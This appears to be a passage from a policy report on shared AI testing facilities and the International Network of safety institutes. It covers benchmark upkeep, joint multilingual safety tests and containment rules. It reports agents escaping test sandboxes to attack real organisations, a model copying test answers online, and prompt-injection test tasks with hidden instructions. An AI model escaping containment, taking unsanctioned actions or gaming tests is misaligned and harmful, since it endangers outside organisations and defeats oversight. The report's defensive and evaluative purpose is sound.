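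Scale's researchers also studied when the models refused to answer. They expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and usually answered it anyway. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale wanted to study how much a model helps a beginner, but Hong and colleagues' biology trial suggests that a model can score high on a benchmark without giving much practical help. To judge the danger, CAISSI would need to know how beginners score on the same questions with only a web search, and whether better answers lead to success in a laboratory.

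DualChem came from a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a US agency and a company do research together. Scale and the government announced the agreement in February 2025. The government chose chemistry, and Scale provided the staff and experience to build the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the data are held back so that people can trust the results, and that analysing the results and making policy are jobs for the government. He would like to repeat the process in other fields. But the first benchmark appeared about 20 months after the announcement, and a testing centre that covers many fields would need to work faster.

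Scale Labs also keeps private questions for its own model rankings, so it has experience as a custodian. But it has private customers, and any developer among them would have an interest in seeing the questions. A shared test bed could require that employees who know the questions not work on projects for developers. The agency should hold a full copy of the questions in case the contract ends, and it could ask another laboratory to write an extra 100 that the company never sees. If a model did much worse on those than on the company's questions, the agency would have a reason to investigate.

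### Why test sets need upkeep

A test also loses value as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues examined this for biology using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They found that many of the tasks no longer gave useful information, but others still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

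In the simplest version of this method, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a question that a model nearly always gets right provides about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time. By this rough measure, DualChem's difficulty is currently good, but it may not stay that way for long.

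Tests can also be wrong from the start. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Even if the other 418 were perfect, a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

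Publishing the problems had made it easier for models to train on them, but it had also made it easier for outsiders to find the faults. Outsiders can't check a secret test this way, so the custodian should let a few outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, starting with those that strong models unexpectedly fail.

METR is short of difficult tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable. If an agent completed three of the five, its estimated success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%.

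More long tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to create, partly because somebody has to do each task to establish how long it takes. If three specialists each tried 50 new 16-hour tasks, they would work 2,400 hours in total, not counting the time to write and check the tasks. Five partners could divide this work by contributing ten tasks each. They would also need a common budget for upkeep, because each partner would otherwise prefer to wait for the others to write new tasks.

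The partners should replace the held-back tasks gradually. If they kept a fifth of the old tasks each year and ran last year's model on the new ones, they could tell whether a lower score meant a worse model or a harder test. They could publish retired tasks so that outsiders can see what the earlier scores measured.

### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026). METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, although dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet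 Until They Are Proven Safe* attributed it to more than 1,200.

Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, harmful software from a test reached 15 outside systems before it was removed. Meta confirmed a similar breach in August, after a similar mistake.

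Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. At that rate, a facility with 2,000 runs a week would have a breach about every five months. The risk depends much more on the type of test than on the number of runs, since most of the 141,000 runs may have had no way to reach a real company.

The rate was much higher in UK AISI's own incident. Its researchers ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI (2026) disclosed that in 10 of those runs, or 8%, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Information Security Buzz reports that the runs used seven models, and Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* attributes all 19 actions to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate for those two models must have been above 8%. The institute was not aware of any real-world harm.

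These incidents have different causes. At Anthropic and Meta, the internet connection was a mistake that a check before the test could have caught. OpenAI's restrictions on its agents failed. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what the models would do with fewer restrictions. A shared facility has to guard against all of these, and good software won't be enough. UK AISI's incident came less than six weeks after it published a Playbook with a whole layer on isolation. InfoCom also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of an environment based on UK AISI's framework and copied test answers from a public website, which spoiled the test.

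### Rules for a shared facility

Tests should have no outside connection by default, and anyone who needs one should have to request it and explain why. Each exception should list the addresses the agent may reach and expire when the test ends. For a closed model, the facility can keep one connection to the developer's computers for prompts and responses, and carry out all the model's actions in a sandbox without internet access. For the most dangerous tests, the developer should bring the model into a secure environment, as Anthropic did for NNSA.

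One named person should be responsible for the boundary between the test network and everything else. In a shared facility, the host and the visiting testers may each assume that the other has checked the connection. Anthropic's breaches happened in a partner's environment, where this kind of misunderstanding can easily arise. The person responsible should try to reach the internet from inside the test network before each test and after any change to the equipment, and sign the result.

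Staff must also monitor each test while it is running. UK AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. But the tests had begun up to three days earlier. A shared test bed should have its own security staff watch outgoing traffic while the researchers follow the agents' actions. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so the test bed should also cut the connection automatically when an agent contacts an unapproved address.

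The person on duty needs the authority to stop a test without asking the developer, the funding agency or the researcher. OpenAI has admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A false alarm might waste a day of computing. To keep staff from hesitating, the partners could agree that nobody has to justify stopping a test in good faith, and that restarting one requires approval from both the boundary's owner and the lead researcher.

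After a breach, the facility should tell the affected organisations first, because they may still have an intruder in their systems. Two of the companies in Anthropic's cases learned of the breach from Anthropic, so the facility cannot assume that victims will notice. It should tell the other partners next, since they may be running the same model with the same settings. The contracts have to permit these warnings in advance. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause written to protect a developer's unreleased model could delay a warning to an affected organisation, such as a hospital.

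Complete logs are necessary here too. Anthropic could find its three cases only by going back over old runs, and UK AISI needed records to count 19 separate actions. The facility should store the logs where the agents cannot change them. It should keep them for several years because investigators may not know what to look for until another organisation reports a similar incident.

### The scientists' letter

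On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter on containment. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatures, dpa-AFX counted 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom found 499 on the list six days later, so people were probably still signing.

The scientists recommended that organisations developing, deploying or testing models capable of cyberattacks initially keep them air-gapped (cut off from the internet and other outside networks). They also want an international body to write standards for safely giving such models more access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a registry and eventually make the incidents public. The recommendations apply to government test beds as well as to companies.

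CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the signatories consider the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

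LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with much of what the letter recommends. The signatories blamed some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and better engineering would prevent an accidental internet connection. The two sides differ more on what will happen as models improve. The Center for AI Safety argues in *AISN #78* that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security, and that reliable containment will probably take years. If so, a sandbox that contains this year's model may not contain next year's, and the facility should have specialists attack its sandbox before it admits each new generation of models.

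A registry would help test beds whichever side is right. If one facility reported that a simulator had an unexpected route to the internet, others using the same simulator could close theirs. Reports should include near misses, where an agent tried and failed to escape, because they reveal weak points before anyone is harmed. Facilities will be reluctant to report if the details become public immediately, so the scientists' proposal to publish them "eventually" is sensible. A fixed period, such as 90 days after the repair, would make it harder to postpone publication indefinitely.

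### What isolation costs

An isolated test is less realistic. Outside the laboratory, an agent can read instructions online, download software and look for help when it gets stuck. If the testers remove all of this, the agent may fail at something it could do in practice, leading them to underestimate the danger. An artificial internet can also show the model that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. UK AISI therefore had a scientific reason for opening the connection in July. It has still changed its evaluation protocols since the incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

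Testers can get much of the realism of a live connection by storing copies of the manuals, software libraries and websites that an agent is likely to need, and by building imitation companies for it to attack. If an agent solves 40% of the tasks with no outside material and 55% with stored copies, the testers know that access to information matters. They can then study the failed runs and add any document whose absence caused a failure. They would have a reason to consider a real connection only if the agent needed to deal with a live service, and even then they could start with one approved address.

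Isolation makes tests less realistic for some systems than for others. A grid assistant in normal service needs little from the internet apart from weather forecasts, which the facility can feed into the test through a one-way link, so an isolated test can be almost as informative as a connected one. A cyber agent needs the internet to do its work, so a shared facility will have to spend more on imitation networks and state clearly that its results may understate the agent's abilities.

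## What joint testing by safety institutes has found

If two facilities each build an imitation internet, the two will differ, and the same agent may do better in one of them. Members of the International Network have tested models together three times, largely to learn how such differences arise. The models are now old, so their scores matter less than what the members learned about translation, scoring, settings and reading logs.

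| | February 2025: languages | July 2025: leaks and fraud | July 2025: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
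| Test material | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking challenges |
| Scoring | One judge model and human annotators | Two judge models and human annotators | Whether the agent found a hidden string of text |

### The first two exercises

Early joint testing showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The US, the UK and Singapore ran the first exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. It took place in San Francisco and the second in Paris, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the exercises.

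Nine members took part in the second exercise: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It tested whether the safeguards that developers build into models work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Members translated the prompts from English into languages including French and Telugu. Singapore ran them with Moonshot, an open testing toolkit, and a third model judged the answers. Speakers of each language then judged the answers too, and their judgment overrode the model's when the two differed.

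Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, even in widely used ones such as Japanese and Mandarin. The gap was at most about 10 to 15%. Both models were worst at resisting attempts to trick them and best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations.

Several things made the results less certain. Literal translations left English names in foreign sentences, and some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so annotators had more trouble deciding what counted as a refusal. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, a model might give a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Annotators occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages had only one run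 and few annotators.

### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The same nine members carried out the third exercise, the largest so far, and reported on it in July 2025. The US took no part, according to Adan and colleagues, although the cybersecurity tests used software written by its centre at NIST. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

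Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud. Members took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about scams such as phishing. Each agent had simulated tools, so it could "send" an email or "transfer" money without affecting anyone. The members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and Singapore ran them all. Annotators then read each agent's stated reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer.

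In 93 of the 156 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not refuse the request and the instruction had no effect. The other 25 were ordinary requests with a risk the user hadn't noticed, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. To pass, the agent had to finish the job safely or ask a question.

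The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, because it also failed an ordinary request if it couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the harmless English tasks failed in execution. The overall pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and France's institute recommended reporting each type of task separately.

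In Canada's tests, the smaller model did eight points better on leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the agents' weaker ability to follow hidden instructions and use tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Both agents refused a request in English to impersonate a phone company and ask a customer to update a payment PIN, but carried it out in Telugu.

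Some differences in results between languages are too large to accept without question. On the same 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, annotators gave the larger model a pass on 31% in English, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. The translations, the annotators and how well the translated tools worked also varied between languages, so these figures are weak evidence that the model is safer for Kiswahili speakers.

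The simulated tools also caused problems. One imitated search on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but did not accept GitHub's usual search syntax, so agents failed when they used that syntax. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". More realistic tools would reduce both problems.

### Machine judges against people

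The two language models that judged the agents disagreed with the human annotators on an average of about 23% and 28% of the tasks. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the annotators. For example, an agent might begin a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. The annotators counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a model sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

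A judge's total can look right even when many of its decisions are wrong. The table below covers the larger agent's English results and converts Japan's percentages for one judge into counts of tasks.

| Type of task | Tasks | People passed | The judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Ordinary request with an unnoticed risk | 25 | 17 | 17 |
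| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge's and the annotators' totals are both 56%, but their decisions must have differed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and these errors cancelled out in the total. A tester who compared only the totals would have concluded that the judge was reliable. Testers should therefore compare the decisions on each task, separately for each type of task.

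Better instructions can help a judge label runs more accurately. The first version of the members' judging prompt listed only ways to fail, so the judge labelled some successful runs as failures. The final version also described passes. It included an instruction to identify the task type, although the testers already knew it. France tested a version without that instruction on another model.

### The cybersecurity tests

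UK AISI led this strand. The members used two public sets of "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The agents attempted each challenge ten times, and the testers changed one setting at a time.

| What the testers changed | Effect on success | What else they observed |
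|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures, and Model F hardly changed | On Intercode, Model E issued about 142% more distinct commands |
| Limit on text processed per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost none | At the lower limit, Model E ran out in about 81% of failed Cybench attempts and Model F in 19% |
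| Wording of the agent's instructions | No clear effect | Model E produced more messages with either alternative |
| Removing the Python or command-line tool | No clear effect | The agents found workarounds, but without the Python tool Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode |
| Number of attempts, up to ten | Not applicable | Uncertainty stopped falling after about five |

The choice of challenges affected success rates much more than any of these settings did. With the standard instructions and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A claim that "the agent solved two thirds of hacking challenges" would therefore mean little without naming the set of challenges.

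The temperature finding also changed between the analysis and the summary. The statistical analysis and the charts show that Model E got worse at high temperatures. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's web summary both name Model F instead, so someone who relied on them would adjust the wrong model.

### What the logs revealed

The two models had similarly low scores on difficult challenges but failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. Model E tended to continue without making progress, and in 55% of its attempts two successive steps of its reasoning were almost the same. A developer would need to fix these problems differently, and a higher token limit would solve neither.

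Faults in the challenges caused some of the agents' failures. The instructions for one Intercode challenge were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. A search of the logs for error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults probably lowered the scores, but they do not explain all the failures, because the agents could still have solved these challenges in other ways.

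A scan by a language model also found problems with internet access in almost all of about 40 hard Intercode challenges and in very few easy ones. The scan makes mistakes, but the pattern could mean that some challenges were hard mainly because the agent lacked something it needed. Before a shared facility runs tests without internet access, it should check for this by having a person or a strong model solve each challenge inside the isolated environment.

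### Why two teams get different scores

If a British and a Japanese laboratory test the same grid assistant and one reports a much higher success rate, part of the gap may be luck. Over ten attempts at each Intercode challenge, Model E had mixed results on 49% of the challenges and Model F on 57%. A laboratory that attempts each task only once will get a somewhat different score every time it runs the test, and also if it draws a different set of tasks.

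The laboratories' harnesses may differ. In the leaks and fraud tests, some of the smaller agent's runs ended in an error because the agent reached the 25-step limit. A harness with a higher limit might have let the agent finish, whether safely or unsafely. Harnesses also cut long outputs at different lengths, so the British assistant might see a whole list of overloaded lines while the Japanese one sees only the beginning.

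Two reports can give the same temperature even when other settings differed. Temperature affects how often a model chooses a less likely word, but two further settings, top-p and top-k, can rule out the least likely words. Model F ran with both limits and Model E with neither, which may be why a high temperature hurt only Model E. South Korea found that temperature had no significant effect on the larger agent in the leaks and fraud tests, so laboratories can't assume that a setting will affect every model equally.

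If one laboratory works in Japanese, someone has to translate the tools as well as the tasks. The Canadian team spelled people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools, but the agents sometimes changed a name back into English letters before searching for it, so the tool found no match and the task failed. A Japanese grid assistant could fail the same way if an operator wrote a substation's name in Japanese but the database held it in English.

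People score the same record differently. For the larger agent's English tasks, the Canadian section of the report gives a pass rate of 57.1%, the Korean section 59.5% and the French section 60%. These figures apparently describe the same run, so they probably differ because of the scoring or the treatment of cases that nobody could score. On the 25 English tasks with an unnoticed risk, Japan's annotators passed the smaller agent on seven and Australia's on three.

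The two laboratories can look for the cause by swapping one thing at a time. They should start with the logs, because rescoring old runs takes little work. If the British laboratory gives the Japanese runs the same score the Japanese laboratory did, scoring is not the cause. The laboratories can then run each other's task files and settings, and after that each other's harness. If none of these swaps explains the difference, they may have received different versions of the model.

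The exercises provide limited evidence on whether different members get the same results from the same test. Singapore ran nearly all of the language, leaks and fraud tests, so these mainly compare languages and annotators. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, but the main statistical model did not include which member ran each test, so it could show the effect of temperature but not whether the three members' results agreed.

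### How large a gap must be

Before looking for a cause, the laboratories should check whether there is anything to explain. Suppose each runs 200 independent tasks. The British laboratory finds 60% success and the Japanese one 52%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

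The gap of eight points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. Even if the two laboratories' tests were identical, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the true difference could be zero or twice the observed gap.

More tasks would settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each laboratory needs about

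(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.08² ≈ 600 tasks.

The laboratories need far fewer tasks if both run the same ones and compare the results task by task. When each draws its own tasks, one may get easier storms, which affects the difference between their results. Sharing tasks removes this effect because an easy storm is easy for both. Suppose the results of the 200 shared tasks are as follows.

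| | Japanese run succeeds | Japanese run fails |
|---|---|---|
| British run succeeds | 92 | 28 |
| British run fails | 12 | 68 |

The success rates are again 60% and 52%. But the two laboratories got the same result on 160 tasks, which tell us nothing about which of them scores higher. On the remaining 40, chance alone should produce a split of about 20 to 20, and the actual split is 28 to 12. The standard error is now

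√(28 + 12 − (28 − 12)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The same gap is now about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With this much agreement between the laboratories, about 240 shared tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 600 separate ones. The comparison also identifies 40 tasks whose logs the engineers should read first.

South Korea compared English and Korean versions of the agent tasks in this way. Of 239 pairs, the agent passed both versions in 62, only the English version in 50, only the Korean version in nine, and neither in 118. The English pass rate was 17 points higher. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives this difference a standard error of 4.4 points, while comparing the pairs gives 3.0. The number of tasks needed depends on the square of this error, so matching the tasks cut that number by about half.

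The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the laboratories made 200 storms by changing small details in ten basic scenarios, they have much less information than 200 independent storms would provide. They should write more scenarios, since running the same ones again would only reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers.

### What the network agreed in February 2026

The members and industry researchers met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare methods for evaluating AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the grid assistant.

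| Point of agreement | What a report on the grid assistant might contain |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives before testing | The decision the test should inform, such as whether operators may use the assistant in storms |
| Make methods open and repeatable | The instructions, settings and scoring rules, with reasons for choosing them |
| Match the settings to the purpose | Whether the testers sought the assistant's best performance or its ordinary performance |
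| Check quality during design and afterwards | How many logs people read and which faults they found |
| Report each evaluation separately | One account of the overload test and another of the test with false log entries |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | A plain sentence on how often the assistant would have overloaded a line |
| Strengthen validity | A margin of error and the main differences between the simulator and a real grid |
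| Consider languages and cultures | Separate results for each language the operators use |

These points are sensible, but they leave the difficult choices to each institute. Two laboratories could both "set clear objectives" and still run tests whose results can't be compared.

The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm;
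- what to measure first when money and time are short;
- how much to publish when details could help someone cause harm;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole system as well as the model inside it.

By July, members had published papers on at least three of these. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on whole systems because people use applications rather than bare models. According to UK AISI, France's institute recommended starting from the decision the results will inform, then running a light test to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. These papers give individual members' advice and don't settle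 the questions for the whole network.

### The guidance of July 2026

The network's guidance for outside evaluators turns some of the agreed points into instructions. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), it also aims to help organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance itself, appeared under the network's initials. It asks evaluators to document or report:

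- why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure;
- the model's version, the company that served it, its settings and whether its safeguards were on;
- each change they made while tuning the test, with the reason and the effect;
- how many attempts they made at each task and how they combined the results;
- the margin of error;
- any remark by the model which suggests that it recognised the test.

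Evaluators should also keep complete logs of the model and any judge model, and record the exact version of the test code. They should check the judge's decisions against people's on a representative sample. A model's abilities may differ depending on which company serves it, because companies can run the same model with different limits or with compressed weights.

To avoid inflated scores, evaluators should choose their prompts using one set of tasks and report results on another. NAAIMES recommends using two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final result, without looking at the final set beforehand.

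This prevents one error but can increase another, the sampling error in the final score. If the two laboratories in the example each kept only 50 of their 200 separate tasks for the final score, the standard error of the difference would double to 9.9 points, and an eight-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. A laboratory with few tasks should probably tune on a small number and keep most of them for the final score.

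The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing tasks to measure what models can do. It leaves out red teaming, studies of people using AI, and how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out agents, the subject of the network's largest exercise, and refers readers to other publications for the extra problems agents raise. UK AISI says members plan to work on agents next. For now, a test bed for the grid assistant would have to combine the guidance with the lessons of July 2025.

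That exercise would have met only some of the later requirements. The members compared judge models with people, kept full records and described many of their own mistakes. The cybersecurity team reported margins of error and made repeated attempts. But the main results on leaks and fraud came from a single run. The report also does not name the models, so an outside laboratory can't repeat the tests on the same versions, though the institutes presumably know which ones they tested.

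### Whether practice has changed

The clearest changes came between one exercise and the next. After the second, annotators asked not to see the judge model's answers while making their own decisions, so in the third Singapore kept those answers in a separate document. The members also used two judge models instead of one and recorded invented facts and inconsistent reasoning, which helped them distinguish an unsafe agent from an incompetent one. These changes affected results that the members later published.

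The third exercise also led Singapore and South Korea to run a new test, because they had noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this test, which used 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. The two institutes combined their scenarios, simulated tools and scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the whole network, so this work may continue through smaller joint projects.

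An effect of the written consensus is harder to find. NIST said in February 2026 that the consensus reflected many of its centre's ongoing efforts, including draft guidance the centre had already released. The network's July guidance builds on the same draft. At least for the US centre, the consensus seems to have put existing practice into a common document. That could still help a new institute or a private evaluator that has no method of its own.

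Agreed methods are also of little use to an institute that cannot run the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the members leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to writing tasks for the tests, but the study found no record of Kenya running a model. To follow the guidance in a test of its own, Kenya's institute would need computing power, access to a model and staff to maintain the software.

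Three or four months is too short to judge the July guidance. No institute appears to have published a comparison of its reports from before and after the guidance, and CAISSI has decided to stop publishing, which makes its practice especially hard to check. As a simple test, each member could publish one routine evaluation in 2027 with all the items the guidance asks for. Another member could then repeat the evaluation on the same tasks, and the two could publish where their results differed.

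## How safety institutes share information across borders

A safety institute needs the test tasks, the logs and the model to repeat another institute's evaluation, and somebody can refuse to supply each of these. Refusal is more likely the more useful the material would be to a competitor, a criminal or a foreign government. Most contracts between institutes and developers are unpublished, so the table below lists the consent each kind of material probably needs.

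| Material | Who must consent | Channel | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and software | The institute that wrote them | Public release, the International Network or exchanges between two institutes | Risk of misuse, for hacking tasks. The need to hold back test questions |
| Summary results | The institute's government and often the developer | A published report, or a private copy for partners | Developer confidentiality. Official policy on what to disclose |
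| Full logs | The developer and the owners of the tasks and data | A secure transfer under a written agreement | Trade secrets, held-back questions, personal data and working attacks |
| Dangerous findings | The government of the institute that made the discovery, including its security agencies | Intelligence and cybersecurity channels | Classification, risk of misuse and national advantage |
| Access to the model | The developer and, in practice, its home government | A voluntary agreement with the developer | Export controls, fear of theft, commercial interests and national advantage |

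A country may also share its tools to help its own firms. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the British government should help make Inspect, UK AISI's free toolkit, the industry standard, partly because British testing firms could then hire people who already know it.

Governments are more guarded about results. In January 2026 the UK government was asked in Parliament whether UK AISI had received recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

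The institute publishes some results afterwards. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a research company's network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. Publishing the result carries little risk, but if the institute published the tasks, it would have to replace them.

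Another institute would need the full logs to check the result. The logs would contain the steps of a successful attack, and OpenAI might regard some of the model's output as a trade secret. One solution is for visiting staff to read the logs at the institute that holds them and take home only their own scores.

### From a discovery to a warning

Safety institutes can share a finding quickly when it is safe to publish. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 15 April, ministers cited the test in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) and warned that Mythos was substantially better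 at cyberattacks than other models.

Other institutes could read both documents without requesting access. In June the UK and Canada used the Five Eyes cybersecurity partnership to urge organisations to act on AI cyber risks. The Five Eyes are the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The Mythos test may have contributed to the appeal, but the two governments' later account of the appeal does not mention the test.

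A more dangerous finding would need a different route. Suppose UK AISI is testing the grid assistant's language model. The model finds an unknown flaw in the software of protective relays, which disconnect faulty power lines, and writes a program that exploits it. Utilities in both Britain and Canada use these relays.

The testers would first repeat the run to make sure the flaw was real. They would then tell the relay manufacturer, which has to repair the software, and the model's developer, which may be able to stop other users from doing the same thing. They would also tell the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where officials would decide how secret the finding was and write a warning for Canada. The warning would need to include the affected relay versions, what an attacker could do, signs of an attack and a temporary defence. The officials could leave out the attack program and,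 if the developer's contract required it, the name of the model, because a Canadian utility can protect its relays without either.

The warning would go through a Five Eyes channel to Canada's cybersecurity agency, which could pass it to Canada's safety institute and the utilities. The Canadian institute could then test other models on the same relay software using its own copy of Inspect. To check the British result itself, it would need the logs and the original model, and therefore the developer's consent. Once utilities had installed the repair, UK AISI could publish a summary.

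Delay could undo much of the benefit. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in October that a central British service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. If British utilities fixed the flaw as quickly and the warning took two weeks to approve, the utilities would be safe about a week before Canada heard about it. Britain could avoid this by approving a short warning first and settling the details afterwards.

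Japan, Singapore and Kenya belong to the International Network but not to the Five Eyes. Unless Britain had another secure arrangement with them, they would have to wait for the public summary, which criminals could also read. This delay matters for software that people use everywhere. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

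### How Britain lost sight of a new model

UK AISI has no legal power to demand models, so it relies on developers to supply them voluntarily. This worked well until the summer of 2026. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

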